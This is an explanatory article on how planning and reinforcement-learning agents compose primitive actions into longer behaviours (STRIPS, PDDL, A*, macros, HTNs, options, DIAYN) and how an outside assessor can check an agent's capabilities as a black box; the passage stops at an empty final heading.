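# How planning agents compose behaviours, and how those behaviours can be described as capabilities that an assessor can check

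## What is the difference between an agent's actions and its capabilities?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses what to do next. Examples include a chess program, a warehouse robot and a language model that edits files on a computer. Each has a fixed set of primitive actions, the smallest choices it can make, such as a chess move, a motor command or a single call to a software tool. People who use or regulate an agent mostly want to know what results it can bring about, which they cannot learn from a list of its primitive actions.

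A small video game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda* illustrates the difference between an agent's actions and its capabilities. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021; presented at a conference in 2022) uses this game. The hero, Link, stands on a grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a monster called Ganon, who never moves. To win, Link has to defeat Ganon and pick up the key, in either order, and then leave through the door.

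The agent that plays Link has five keystrokes. W, A, S and D stand for up, left, down and right. Each moves Link one cell if Link already faces that way and the cell is free. If Link faces another way, the keystroke only turns Link to face that way. E defeats Ganon, picks up the key or opens the door, provided that Link is in the next cell and facing the target. A user who knows what each keystroke does still doesn't know whether the agent can beat Ganon.

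### States, plans and policies

Verma and colleagues model an agent as a triple ⟨S, A, T⟩. S is the set of all states, where a state is a complete snapshot of the game at one moment. A is the set of primitive actions. The transition function T: S × A → S gives the next state for each state and action. They assume that the agent sees the whole state and that the game is deterministic, so pressing the same key in the same state always has the same result.

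A goal is a set of states G ⊆ S, any of which would satisfy the user. Many states meet the goal "Link has the key", because it doesn't specify where Link is standing. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a state in G, and it may be useless from another starting state. A policy, Π: S → A, gives an action for every state, though not necessarily a good one.

### Preconditions and effects

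A transition function written as a table would need one row for each pair of state and action, which is impractical for all but very small problems. Planning researchers use a much shorter notation that goes back to STRIPS, a problem-solving program that the Stanford Research Institute built for its robot. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes the world by a list of logical statements. ATR(a) means that the robot is at place a, and AT(B, b) means that box B is at place b. AT and ATR are predicates. Filling in a predicate with particular objects gives a statement that is true or false in a given state.

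Each operator, or step in a plan, has preconditions, which must hold before the planner may use it, and effects, which consist of a list of statements to delete and a list to add. For example, the operator for pushing an object k from place m to place n has the precondition that the robot and the object are both at m. Applying it deletes those two statements and adds that the robot and the object are both at n.

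Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in an earlier technical note also titled *STRIPS*, named only what an action changes and assumed that all other statements remain true. This convention removed the need for the explicit rules in an earlier system by Cordell Green, which required one for every relation that an action leaves alone, for instance that boxes stay put when the robot walks across the room.

Fikes and Nilsson's operators were not especially small. One described taking the robot through a doorway. They kept the operator, the description the planner reasons with, separate from the "action routine", the program that moves the robot. So the form "if this holds beforehand, that will hold afterwards" can describe a behaviour of any length, however the behaviour is carried out.

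The modern descendant of this notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A committee wrote it for a planning competition in 1998 so that different planners could work on the same problems. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, kept preconditions and effects, kept the assumption that unmentioned facts persist, and replaced the delete list with plain negation. Here is the keystroke W, in words, for the case where it moves Link. If Link is in some cell and faces up, and the cell above is empty, then after the keystroke Link is in the cell above and the old cell is empty. In PDDL this becomes:

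```
(:action press-w
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at link ?from) (above ?to ?from)
                     (facing-up) (clear ?to))
  :effect (and (at link ?to) (not (at link ?from))
               (clear ?from) (not (clear ?to))))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables, which the planner fills in with particular cells. The case where W only turns Link needs its own entry.

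Ghallab and colleagues designed PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain and deliberately left out what they called advice, meaning hints about which actions serve which goals. An excellent planner and a very poor one can therefore use the same PDDL file for the Zelda-like game, and nothing in the file accounts for the difference between them.

### Why capabilities belong to the algorithm

Behaviour synthesis is any process of search, learning or program writing that combines an agent's primitive actions into a longer behaviour. A capability is a result that the agent can bring about from given conditions through this process. Verma and colleagues make the same distinction between actions and capabilities. They describe actions as the choices open to an agent that has learned nothing, and capabilities as products of its planning and learning algorithms, which an update can change even if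 the actions stay the same.

Suppose a level's grid is a single corridor, with Link in cell 1 facing right, Ganon in cell 4, the key in cell 6 and the door in cell 8. The shortest way to defeat Ganon is D, D, E. Repeating those three keystrokes gets the key, and repeating them again opens the door, so the three results take three, six and nine keystrokes from the start.

Two agents that can press the same five keys may differ in what they can achieve in the level. One tries every sequence of up to five keystrokes, 3,905 in all, and gives up if none reaches the goal. The other tries every sequence of up to nine, about 2.4 million. Both succeed when asked from the start to defeat Ganon, but only the second succeeds when asked to get the key or open the door. An engineer could turn one agent into the other by changing a single number in the code, without changing the list of keystrokes.

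The way the user sets the task also matters. If the user asks the five-step agent for Ganon first, then the key, then the door, each goal is only three keystrokes away and the agent completes the level. The agent cannot open the door from the start of the level when the door is the only goal it receives, and saying only that it "cannot open the door" leaves out those conditions. A capability always depends on conditions, including how the task is worded.

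Training, like search depth, can change an agent's capabilities without changing the actions available to it. A third agent might follow a learned policy trained only on levels that ended as soon as Ganon fell. It might press D, D, E correctly and then do nothing sensible, because its training never rewarded anything after Ganon's defeat. More training could teach it to get the key, or make it worse at handling Ganon, while the five keys it can press stay the same.

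Verma and colleagues encountered this difference in their experiments on the Zelda-like game and three others. Some of their agents searched for a route with the standard algorithm A*, and others followed hand-written policies. The researchers asked both kinds whether they could get from one state to another. Many of these requests failed on the policy agents because the states did not lie along the route that the policy happened to take. The experiment measured how many questions an assessor needs and did not set out to compare agents, but it shows that agents with identical controls can give different answers to the same question.

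Their mathematics is a little looser than their prose. A capability formally counts as "realizable" if, from every matching state, *some* sequence of primitive actions leads to the promised result. In the corridor, such a sequence exists for the key even if the agent only ever presses W, because its existence depends only on the game. Their procedure makes up for much of this in practice, because it gives the agent the task and records whether it achieves the result on its own.

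The distinction between actions and capabilities applies to large AI systems as well as small planners. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with controls hardly richer than Link's, consisting of at most five keys, an undo, and a click on one cell of a 64-by-64 grid. People could solve every game with these controls, but frontier AI systems scored below 1% as of March 2026.

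By October 2026 the scores had changed considerably, and they depended heavily on the software around the model. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 38.3 on the public games in a simple harness (the program that controls what a model sees, what it remembers and when it acts). The same model scores 100 in harnesses that people helped to develop. Agents earn credit for finished levels, but less if they use more actions than a human baseline. Some of the difference surely comes from the engineers' understanding of these games, which is built into the software. That understanding still contributes to what the system can do, which is why Lehmann and Vahdati measure the capability of the model and harness together.

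Their own experiment comes close to a direct test of what an update does. They had models write a harness and revise it twice, without changing the models themselves, and scored each version on twenty games not used in the revisions. In one case the score rose by about 31 points (95% interval 10 to 52), and in another it fell by about 17 (95% interval 5 to 28). Repeated runs confirmed the direction of both changes, but their sizes are uncertain. An assessor who relied on a test from before the revisions would have badly misjudged either system afterwards.

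### From pixels to words

To describe a capability, a user needs words for states, and these words are nearly always coarser than the states the agent works with. *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, a 2025 tutorial by Srivastava and Verma, gives an example in which the agent's state is a list of pixel colours, while the user describes the same moment in a handful of statements: Link is at 6,3, Ganon at 5,3, the key at 9,4 and the door at 9,2.

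The link between the two is an abstraction function, f: S → S̃, where S̃ is the set of states that the user's vocabulary can express. Each predicate has a test that returns true or false for a detailed state, and f(s) is the set of statements that are true in s. The inverse, f⁻¹(s̃), is the set of all detailed states that fit the description s̃.

That set often has more than one member. The vocabulary for the Zelda-like game has predicates for where things are, whether Link is next to something, whether Ganon is alive and whether Link has the key, but none for the direction Link faces. If Link is at 6,3 and Ganon is at 5,3, the screen can show four different pictures, with Link facing up, down, left or right, and all four map to the same described state.

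Because of this loss, "If Link is next to Ganon, pressing E defeats Ganon" is false, since it holds for only one of the four pictures. "If Link is next to Ganon, the agent can defeat Ganon" can be true for all four, since a competent agent first turns if it needs to. One of the capability descriptions that Verma and colleagues obtained has this second form, with no mention of keystrokes. If the player is in one cell and a living monster is in a neighbouring cell, the player can reach a state where the monster is defeated and its cell is empty.

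Users seem to find descriptions of capabilities easier to work with than keystrokes. Verma and colleagues showed 41 people the keystrokes and 43 people six capabilities, and asked everyone how Link could get from one pictured state to another. The capability group was faster on all five questions and got more of them right. I would be cautious about the size of the advantage, because the two groups also had different answers to choose from, and a long string of keystrokes takes more work to check than a short list of capabilities.

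### What an outsider can check

This raises two problems. The first is how an agent with five keys reaches a result that takes nine or ninety keystrokes, since there are nearly two million sequences of length nine alone. The second is how an assessor, someone outside the agent's developer who wants to know what it can do, can describe those results without seeing the algorithm that produces them. The agent is usually a black box to the assessor, who can run and observe it but can't see how it works.

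A description helps an assessor only if it is checkable, meaning that it predicts the result of a test that could have turned out differently. "The agent is strong in combat" is not checkable, because no particular game would contradict it. Neither is "The agent can press E", because it is true of every program that plays the game. "From the start of the corridor, asked only for the key, the agent ends up holding the key" is checkable. The agent that looks nine steps ahead does this and the one that looks five steps ahead does not, which an assessor can confirm with one run of each.

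The words in the description also need to be defined. Haslum points out in *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* that predicates in a PDDL file have no meaning beyond what the actions and the initial state give them. Renaming "alive" to "purple" throughout would make no difference to a planner. An assessor therefore needs to know the test that determines whether each predicate is true, and how crude that test is. In a toy-block example from Verma and colleagues, "a is on b" counts as true whenever a is directly above b at any height, so a block two levels up is "on" the bottom one.

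An assessor can use such tests to compare rival descriptions of a capability, and Verma and colleagues base their method for discovering capabilities on this idea. Suppose one description requires Ganon to be alive before the agent can use the "defeat Ganon" capability, and another requires Ganon to be dead already. The assessor puts Link beside a living Ganon and asks the agent to reach the same state with Ganon gone. If the agent succeeds, the description that requires a dead Ganon is wrong, and the assessor discards it.

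The surviving candidate is still unproved, because it covers every state that fits its preconditions and the agent has succeeded from only one of them. A policy trained only on approaches from the left could pass this test and fail from the right. The description would then be false, because "next to" covers both sides. The assessor would find this out only by starting Link on the right.

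## How does a planner build long behaviours from primitive actions?

A planner is a program that searches for a plan, given a model of the available actions, a starting state and a goal. Several of the main techniques come from the robot project for which Fikes and Nilsson wrote STRIPS. In a retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) list among its results the A* search algorithm, programs that learn macro-actions, and ABSTRIPS, which makes a rough plan before a detailed one.

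### Forward search with A*

Forward search starts from the current state and tries actions until a sequence of them reaches the goal. In the room below, A is the agent, K is a key, D is a locked door and # is a wall.

```
######
#K.###
##.###
#A...D
######
```

The agent has five primitive actions: up, down, left, right and "use". Unlike Link, it doesn't have to turn before it moves. "Use" picks up the key if the agent is standing on it, and unlocks the door if the agent has the key and is next to the door. The goal is to stand in the doorway. The shortest plan has twelve steps: right, up, up, left, use, right, down, down, right, right, use, right. There are 5¹² sequences of that length, or about 244 million.

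A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, avoids trying most of the possible sequences of actions. It keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet explored, with three numbers for each. g is the number of steps taken to reach the state, h is an estimate of the steps still needed, and f = g + h is an estimate of the length of a whole plan through that state. A* repeatedly removes the state with the lowest f from the list, works out where each action leads from it, and adds any new states. It stops when a state it removes satisfies the goal.

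The estimate h usually comes from an easier version of the problem, in this case a room without inner walls. For an agent without the key, h adds up the distance to the key, one step to pick it up, five steps to the cell beside the door, one to unlock the door and one to step out. At the start that makes 2 + 1 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 10, two fewer than the true number. After A* has explored two states, it has these figures:

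| Where the agent is | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| One cell right of the start | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| In the gap above that cell | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Two cells right of the start | 2 | 12 | 14 |

A* therefore continues through the gap towards the key. Along the best route, f stays at 12, and A* explores twelve states before it takes the doorway off the list. If the estimate ignored the key, f would be 5 for every cell from the start to the door, and A* would explore the route to the locked door first.

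A* returns a shortest possible plan because h never exceeds the true number of remaining steps. Any shorter plan would pass through states with a lower f, and A* would have explored those first.

The room has only 22 distinct states: seven positions without the key, seven with the key and the door locked, and eight once the door is unlocked. In most of the 244 million sequences, the agent bumps into walls or returns to states it has already been in, and A* avoids a lot of work by recognising states it has already reached. But each independent yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states. Adding twenty light switches that the agent could flip from any cell would bring the total to about 23 million.

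With this estimate, A* avoids most of these states. Since h is two steps too low at the start, each state reached by flipping one switch there has f = 11, and A* must explore all twenty such states before it finishes. If h were ten steps too low, A* would have to explore more than 430,000 states in which the agent had only flipped switches without moving. The estimate's error is usually larger for longer plans, so the number of states A* explores tends to grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

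### Storing a solved plan as a macro-action

A planner can shorten its plans by treating several actions as one step. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, extended STRIPS to save its solutions so that it could reuse them as single steps. In their example, the robot goes from room R1 through door D1 into room R2, then pushes BOX1 back through the same door into R1. Saved in that form, the plan would work only for that box, that door and those rooms.

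Replacing each name with a variable isn't enough. The plan would still require the robot to end up in the room where it began, which is a coincidence of the example. The replacement could also remove a name that matters, for instance if the second step were a special push that works only from R2.

To turn a plan into a reusable macro-action, the procedure gives every occurrence of a name in the plan's starting conditions its own variable, then repeats the proof that each step's preconditions hold. The proof makes two variables equal only where the plan would fail otherwise. For example, the robot has to enter the room that contains the box, but it can come from one room and push the box into another. The stored macro-action is to go through door d1 from room r1 to room r2, then push object b through door d2 from r2 to room r3.

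After generalising a plan for pushing two boxes to two places, the planner could still use one box in both roles and infer that it was in two places at once. Fikes and colleagues fixed this by having the planner treat the first box as still in place only if the second is a different box.

A table for each macro records which facts each step needs and where those facts come from. The planner can therefore use part of a macro and skip the rest, and the program that runs the robot can check which part still applies. In one experiment, a box blocked the door from the second room to the third, and the robot used the same stored macro to go through a fourth room instead.

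Fikes and colleagues timed STRIPS with and without macros on a sequence of five related problems. Macros cut the solving time for the second problem from 9:42 (minutes and seconds) to 3:54, and for the fourth from 14:09 to 4:37, but for the third only from 7:03 to 6:34. STRIPS could not solve the fifth without macros, but with them it found an eleven-step plan in about nine minutes. The sequence was designed to show macros at work, so the conditions were favourable.

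Macros are also useful when reaching one subgoal means disturbing another. *Macro-Operators* (1985) gives the example of Rubik's Cube, which other general-purpose methods fail to solve. A macro can disturb the solved part of the cube, then restore it before the macro ends.

### Computing what a macro does

A planner that knows each action's preconditions and effects can compute those of a macro. *Reformulation Techniques for Automated Planning* (Alarnaouti, Baryannis and Vallati, 2023) gives the rule for an action a followed by an action b. Here "add" is the set of facts that an action makes true, "del" is the set that it makes false, ∪ combines two sets, and \ removes the members of the second set from the first.

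```
pre(ab) = pre(a) ∪ (pre(b) \ add(a))
add(ab) = (add(a) ∪ add(b)) \ del(b)
del(ab) = (del(a) ∪ del(b)) \ add(b)
```

The last two steps of the escape work out as follows:

| | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | beside door, has key, door locked | door unlocked | door locked |
| Step out | beside door, door unlocked | in doorway | beside door |
| Unlock, then step out | beside door, has key, door locked | door unlocked, in doorway | door locked, beside door |

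The macro's preconditions don't include "door unlocked" because the unlocking step makes it true. To build a longer macro, the planner applies the rule again with the next action.

The rule needs a safeguard because it can give preconditions for a sequence that always fails. For "drop the key, then unlock the door", it gives "beside door, has key, door locked". All three can be true, but the second step will fail because the first has removed the key. Botea, Enzenberger and colleagues (2011), in *Macro-FF*, reject any pair in which the first action deletes something the second needs. They also found the rule impractical to apply in richer versions of PDDL, where an effect may depend on a further condition or apply to every object of some kind. For those versions, they stored macros as plain lists of actions and had the planner work out the conditions each time it used one.

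A related calculation works backwards from the goal. It is explained in a recent blog post that reuses the title of the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*. The calculation starts with the desired facts, removes those that the last action adds, includes those that the action needs, and repeats this for the action before. If the goal is "in doorway", the two door actions again require the agent to be beside the locked door with the key. The post's author and colleagues used this method to turn solved plans into reusable rules for a planner called Moose. They report that Moose solves more problems than leading planners, and faster, though the post openly advertises their paper.

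A macro therefore comes with the kind of description an assessor wants, but that description covers only one sequence of actions. The macro above requires a locked door, although an agent beside an unlocked door can also get out by stepping through. The capability "get out of the room" has broader conditions than any one macro that achieves it.

### When macros slow the planner down

Suppose the planner has stored the escape as three macros: fetch the key (five actions), carry it to the cell beside the door (five), and unlock the door and leave (two). It now has eight choices at each step instead of five, but needs only three steps. There are 8³ = 512 sequences of that length, compared with 244 million before.

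On a different twelve-step task where none of the macros helps, the eight choices give 8¹² sequences, about 69 billion, which is 281 times as many as without macros. By this count, the three macros reduce the search only if they shorten a twelve-step plan to nine steps or fewer.

The count exaggerates the harm to a planner that recognises repeated states, because a macro reaches only states that the primitive actions can also reach. But the planner still has to check in every state whether each macro applies. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, require the total benefit of such learned knowledge to outweigh the total effort of these checks. Planning researchers call this the utility problem, a name they trace to Steven Minton's 1988 work. Fikes and colleagues had already warned that a planner that never discards plans could be overwhelmed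 by them. They suggested discarding rarely used plans, but hadn't tried it.

Later systems are more selective. MORRIS, described in Minton's *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving* (1985), keeps part of a plan if it comes up often or helps with a difficult subproblem. Botea and colleagues tried two methods. One gives the planner all the candidate macros on easy training problems and counts how often each appears in a solution. They kept only the best two, each two actions long, in domains with five to nine operators. The other method solves each training problem with and without a macro and ranks the macro by how much search it saves, giving more weight to problems with longer solutions. *On-the-fly Macros* (2008) avoids the selection problem by generating macros for the current state during the search.

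Another remedy is to delete the actions that a macro replaces. Alarnaouti and colleagues use the example of a robot that picks up balls, carries them to another room and drops them. Once a macro covers the whole delivery, an engineer can remove "pick" and "drop" from the model, and the planner can still deliver every ball. But the planner can no longer make a plan that ends with the robot holding a ball, although the robot's arm works as before.

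### Hierarchical task networks

A macro lists one sequence of actions. In a hierarchical task network (HTN), a person writes down several ways of doing a job and the conditions for each. A primitive task is an action the agent can carry out directly. A compound task, such as "escape the room", is one the planner must break into smaller tasks, and each permitted way of doing so is called a method. In a process called decomposition, the planner replaces each compound task with the tasks in a suitable method until only primitive tasks remain.

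An HTN for the room might look like this:

```
escape-room
  if the door is unlocked:    go-to(beside door), right
  if the door is locked:      get-key, go-to(beside door), use, right

get-key
  if the agent has the key:   nothing to do
  otherwise:                  go-to(key), use

go-to(place)
  if the agent is there:      nothing to do
  otherwise:                  move to a free neighbouring cell, go-to(place)
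```

The door starts locked, so "escape-room" becomes get-key, go-to(beside door), use, right. The agent doesn't have the key, so "get-key" becomes go-to(key), use. Applying the go-to method four times gives right, up, up, left, which brings the agent to the key. The walk to the door becomes right, down, down, right, right. Together these make the same twelve-step plan as before. The planner still has to search for each walk, and to backtrack if it picks a bad cell, but it doesn't have to discover that the agent needs the key before the door.

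Methods contain the kind of advice that PDDL's designers left out. The advice makes the planner faster but limits it to what the methods' author thought of. If the room had a second door, already unlocked, forward search could use it, but the network above could not because its methods mention only the original door.

Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in the 1990s that HTN planning is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. STRIPS planning with a fixed, finite set of objects is decidable because there are only finitely many states to check, but in an HTN, a method can call itself and make the list of unfinished tasks grow without limit. Their proof turns two grammars into two compound tasks whose actions must alternate, so that a plan exists exactly when both grammars can produce the same string. No algorithm can decide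 that for every pair of grammars. HTN planning becomes decidable if methods can't call themselves, directly or through other tasks, or if the author fixes the order of all the tasks, as in the escape network.

An HTN also includes names for its longer behaviours, such as "get-key". The planner treats these names as arbitrary labels, as it does the names of predicates in a PDDL file, so an assessor who had the network would still need to check that "get-key" leaves the agent with the key.

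### Planning without the details first

Fikes and colleagues suggested in 1972 that a planner might leave minor preconditions out of its first attempt. For example, it could ignore closed doors, because the robot can usually open them when it gets there. ABSTRIPS, which Earl Sacerdoti published in 1974, works this way. It ranks preconditions by importance and makes a plan that satisfies only the most important ones. Then it restores the others level by level, adding whatever steps they require.

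In the example room, the planner could first ignore where the agent has to stand and consider only whether the agent has the key, whether the door is unlocked and whether the agent is out. It then finds a three-step abstract plan: pick up the key, unlock the door, step out. The planner refines this plan by finding a walk to the right place for each step. This divides the problem into searches of five, six and one actions, with 5⁵ + 5⁶ + 5 = 18,755 sequences in total instead of 244 million.

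The result depends on which details the planner ignores. If it ignores the lock, its abstract plan is to go right four times. When the planner adds the lock back, the agent has already reached the door, and has to go back for the key and then return to the door. The refined plan has sixteen steps, four more than necessary.

Some abstract plans cannot be refined. If a wall blocks the gap below the key, the abstract plan is still to pick up the key, unlock the door and step out, but the agent has no path to the key. Refinement can also fail because one step prevents a later one, for example if a gate shuts the agent in as soon as it picks up the key. The planner then has to find another abstract plan, and its work on refining the first is wasted. Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang later used the term "downward refinement property" for cases where every abstract plan can be refined whenever the problem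 has a solution.

Failure at the abstract level is more informative than success. Removing preconditions never rules out a plan that solves the original problem, so if the simplified problem has no plan, the original has none either. If the abstract search succeeds, the planner still has to try to refine the plan it found.

A planner can choose for itself which details to ignore. *Integrating abstraction and explanation-based learning in PRODIGY* (1991) describes a planner that builds its own hierarchy of simplified problems and also learns rules to guide its search. The combination performed better than either method alone.

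Abstract planning gives short, high-level descriptions, such as "the agent can pick up the key", that are much like the capability descriptions a user would want. But each is true only in states from which the planner can fill in the steps the description leaves out, and the abstract plan doesn't show which states those are.

### From the outside

An assessor who cannot see the model has none of these descriptions. Computing a macro's preconditions requires the preconditions and effects of its parts, and the names in a task network are hidden inside the program. The assessor sees only that the agent makes twelve moves and leaves the room, and any of the planners above could have produced that execution trace.

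Changing the room can reveal a difference between the agents. Suppose the assessor walls off the key and adds an unlocked second door that the agent can reach. A forward-search planner whose goal is to get outside will leave through the new door, while an agent that follows the escape network will fail because it still needs the key. The assessor doesn't need to know what kind of planner either agent uses to see that, at least in that room, only one can escape without the key.

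## How does a learning agent acquire behaviours it can reuse?

Unlike a planner, a reinforcement learner usually starts without a model of what each action does. It acts, observes the next state and a number called the reward, and gradually changes its policy to collect more reward. Most learners also discount future rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is five steps away counts as 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there.

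Like a planner, a learning agent struggles with long tasks when it chooses one keystroke at a time. Random keystrokes rarely get it through a locked door twelve steps away, and when they do, the agent can't easily tell which keystrokes mattered. Reusable behaviours help with both problems, if the agent can acquire them.

### Options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defined an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The agent may start the option in any state in the set I, then follows the policy π, and stops with probability β(s) on reaching state s. With an option for opening a door, the agent might start wherever there is a door, reach for the knob, grasp and turn it, and stop once the door is open. A primitive action is an option that lasts one step.

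Unlike a macro-action, an option can respond to what happens while it runs. The main example in the paper is a grid of four rooms, where each move goes in the chosen direction with probability 2/3 and otherwise in one of the other three directions. In a fixed sequence of five moves, all five go as intended in only about 13% of attempts. With the options for walking to a doorway, the agent chooses each move based on its current cell, so after a slip it continues from wherever it is.

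The triple resembles a capability description, with I in place of the preconditions. However, although the agent may start the option anywhere in I, the definition does not guarantee that it will succeed from there. An option can also stop because it has failed. For example, an option for docking a robot with its battery charger might stop when the robot has docked or when the charger is out of sight.

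### Choosing among options

Let Q(s, o) be the value of starting option o in state s and choosing the best available options afterwards. If o runs for k steps, collects discounted reward r on the way and stops in state s′, then

```
Q(s, o) = E[ r + γ^k · max Q(s′, o′) ]
```

where E is the average over everything that chance might do, and the maximum is over the options o′ that the agent may start in s′. A learner doesn't know this average, so after each option it moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just observed:

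```
Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α · [ r + γ^k · max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]
```

Suppose the agent in the locked room has three options that match the planner's macros: fetch the key, carry it to the door, and leave. It earns a reward of 1 on reaching the doorway, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.25. Leaving takes two steps and the reward comes on the second, so leaving is worth 0.9 to an agent beside the door with the key. Suppose the agent already knows this value and its estimate for carrying the key is 0.40. It then carries the key to the door in five steps and earns nothing on the way. The observed value is 0 + 0.9⁵ × 0.9 = 0.531, so the new estimate is 0.40 + 0.25 × (0.531 − 0.40) = 0.433.

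With this rule, each run extends the reward's effect on the value estimates back by one decision. If α were 1 and the agent took the same route every time, the reward would affect the estimate at the start of the room after three runs with the three options, and after twelve with primitive actions.

Sutton and colleagues found a similar saving when they gave a planner the doorway options for the four rooms. When the goal was in a doorway, the planner found the best policy for the whole grid in two rounds of calculation, whereas with primitive actions the correct values spread by one cell per round. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the planner needed primitive actions as well as the doorway options. Options make a good policy easier to find, but they never raise the best achievable value, because an agent can always make the same moves one at a time.

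The same paper describes how to learn a model of each option that predicts where the option will stop. This is close to what an assessor wants, except that the model multiplies the probability of each final state by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor and k is the number of steps taken. If γ is 0.9, a doorway that the agent is certain to reach after five steps gets 0.59, and so does one that it reaches after a single step with probability 0.66. An assessor would have to separate the probability of reaching a state from the number of steps it takes.

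### Subgoals from the layout of the states

Sutton and colleagues left open where options come from and assumed that somebody supplies the subgoals. Each doorway option has its own reward, which is 1 for stopping in the right doorway and 0 for leaving the room any other way. In one experiment the agent only moved at random and still learned all eight doorway options, because every move gave it information about how to reach each doorway. An agent can therefore have a skill that it has never used and that its execution traces would not show.

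Doorways make good subgoals because they are bottlenecks, states that connect two large groups of states with few other links between them. Researchers in the early 2000s automated the search for bottlenecks. Some looked for states that the agent visits often on successful runs but not on unsuccessful ones. Others divided the graph of states into densely connected regions and chose the states linking those regions as subgoals.

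Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, use a modern form of this idea in an agent called Wayfarer. It relies on the graph Laplacian, L = D − W, where W records how strongly each pair of states is connected and D holds each state's total on its diagonal. Take six states in two "rooms". States 1, 2 and 3 connect to one another, as do 4, 5 and 6, and the only door is between 3 and 4. The equation Lu = λu has a trivial solution in which every state gets the same number. The next smoothest solution is:

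| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | −0.56 | −1 | −1 |

The number changes by at most 0.44 between neighbours inside a room and by 1.12 at the door. Wayfarer trains two options for each such feature. One earns reward when u rises and the other when it falls, so here they learn to cross the door in opposite directions.

A video game has too many possible screens to write out the matrix, so a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, estimates the features from experience. The network could learn a countdown timer as a feature, because it also changes slowly and smoothly, and an option could then collect reward as the timer changes without the agent doing anything. To avoid this, Lintunen and Machado also train the network to infer the agent's actions from what changed on the screen, which steers the features towards things the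 agent can influence.

In an October 2026 paper, Wayfarer's developers claim the best results so far on ten difficult Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, with the largest gains in games that require long exploration, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Wayfarer's options keep changing as its features change. The agent appears to use them mostly at the edge of what it has explored and to go back to primitive actions once an area is familiar. By the end of training, much of what the options contributed may therefore be in the agent's policy over primitive actions, and a list of its options would not include it.

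### Learning options from the task reward

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) describes a way to learn options without subgoals. The engineer chooses only the number of options. The learner adjusts each option's policy and stopping probabilities together to increase the reward on the task. To adjust the stopping probability in a state, it compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again. If continuing is worth 0.5 and choosing again is worth 0.6, the option becomes more likely to stop there.

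In the four rooms, the researchers moved the goal after 1,000 runs. On average over 350 repetitions, the option-critic agent recovered faster than two learners that used only primitive actions. Its options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had marked doorways as important. With eight options, it also beat DQN, an early neural-network learner, on three of the four Atari games tested.

However, the task reward does little to encourage long options, because primitive actions are enough for any task. Options tended to get shorter during training until Bacon and colleagues added a small margin in favour of continuing. They also let the agent start every option in every state, as most methods for discovering options did. I, the part of the triple that looked most like a precondition, is then the set of all states, so an assessor learns nothing from it.

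### Skills without a task reward

An agent can also acquire skills before anyone gives it a task. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method for this called DIAYN. At the start of each run, the program draws a label z at random, say from 1 to 4, and gives it to the policy, which chooses actions from the state and the label together. A second network, the classifier, looks at each state that the agent reaches and guesses the label. At every step the agent earns

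```
r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)
```

where q(z|s) is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label and p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. The classifier learns to guess better, and the policy learns to reach states that make the label easier to guess. The policy with z fixed at one value is a skill.

If four labels are equally likely and the classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right one, the reward is log(0.9/0.25), or about 1.28 nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

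| Probability the classifier gives to the true label | Reward in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.92 |
| 0.25 (no better than chance) | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 1.00 | 1.39 |

The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between states and labels, I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S). H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees a state, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With four labels, the mutual information cannot exceed log 4, or 1.39.

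The term −log p(z) is a constant here, but dropping it would change the agent's behaviour. Because log q(z|s) is never positive, without the constant the agent would do best by ending every run as soon as possible.

DIAYN keeps p(z), the probability of drawing each skill label, fixed because an earlier method that learned these probabilities soon drew only a handful of labels, so the skills that were already the most distinctive got all the practice. The classifier sees states but not actions, since an observer can't tell how hard a robot arm grips a cup that doesn't move. The policy also earns a bonus for acting randomly. This pushes the skills apart, because a skill with random actions has to stay in states far from those of other skills to remain recognisable.

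Eysenbach and colleagues tried the method on simulated robots. A two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve. One of the learned skills solved each of several standard tasks, although the agent had never received the reward for that task.

The researchers also took the best skill for a task and trained it further. It improved faster than a policy trained from scratch, though their comparison did not count the first phase of training. A controller that picked a new skill every few steps got the cheetah over hurdles and the ant through five waypoints in order, and did better than learners without skills. The agent was also tested on imitation, where it chose the skill that best matched an expert's recorded states. It reproduced three of four behaviours but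 failed at a handstand.

### Rewarding distance

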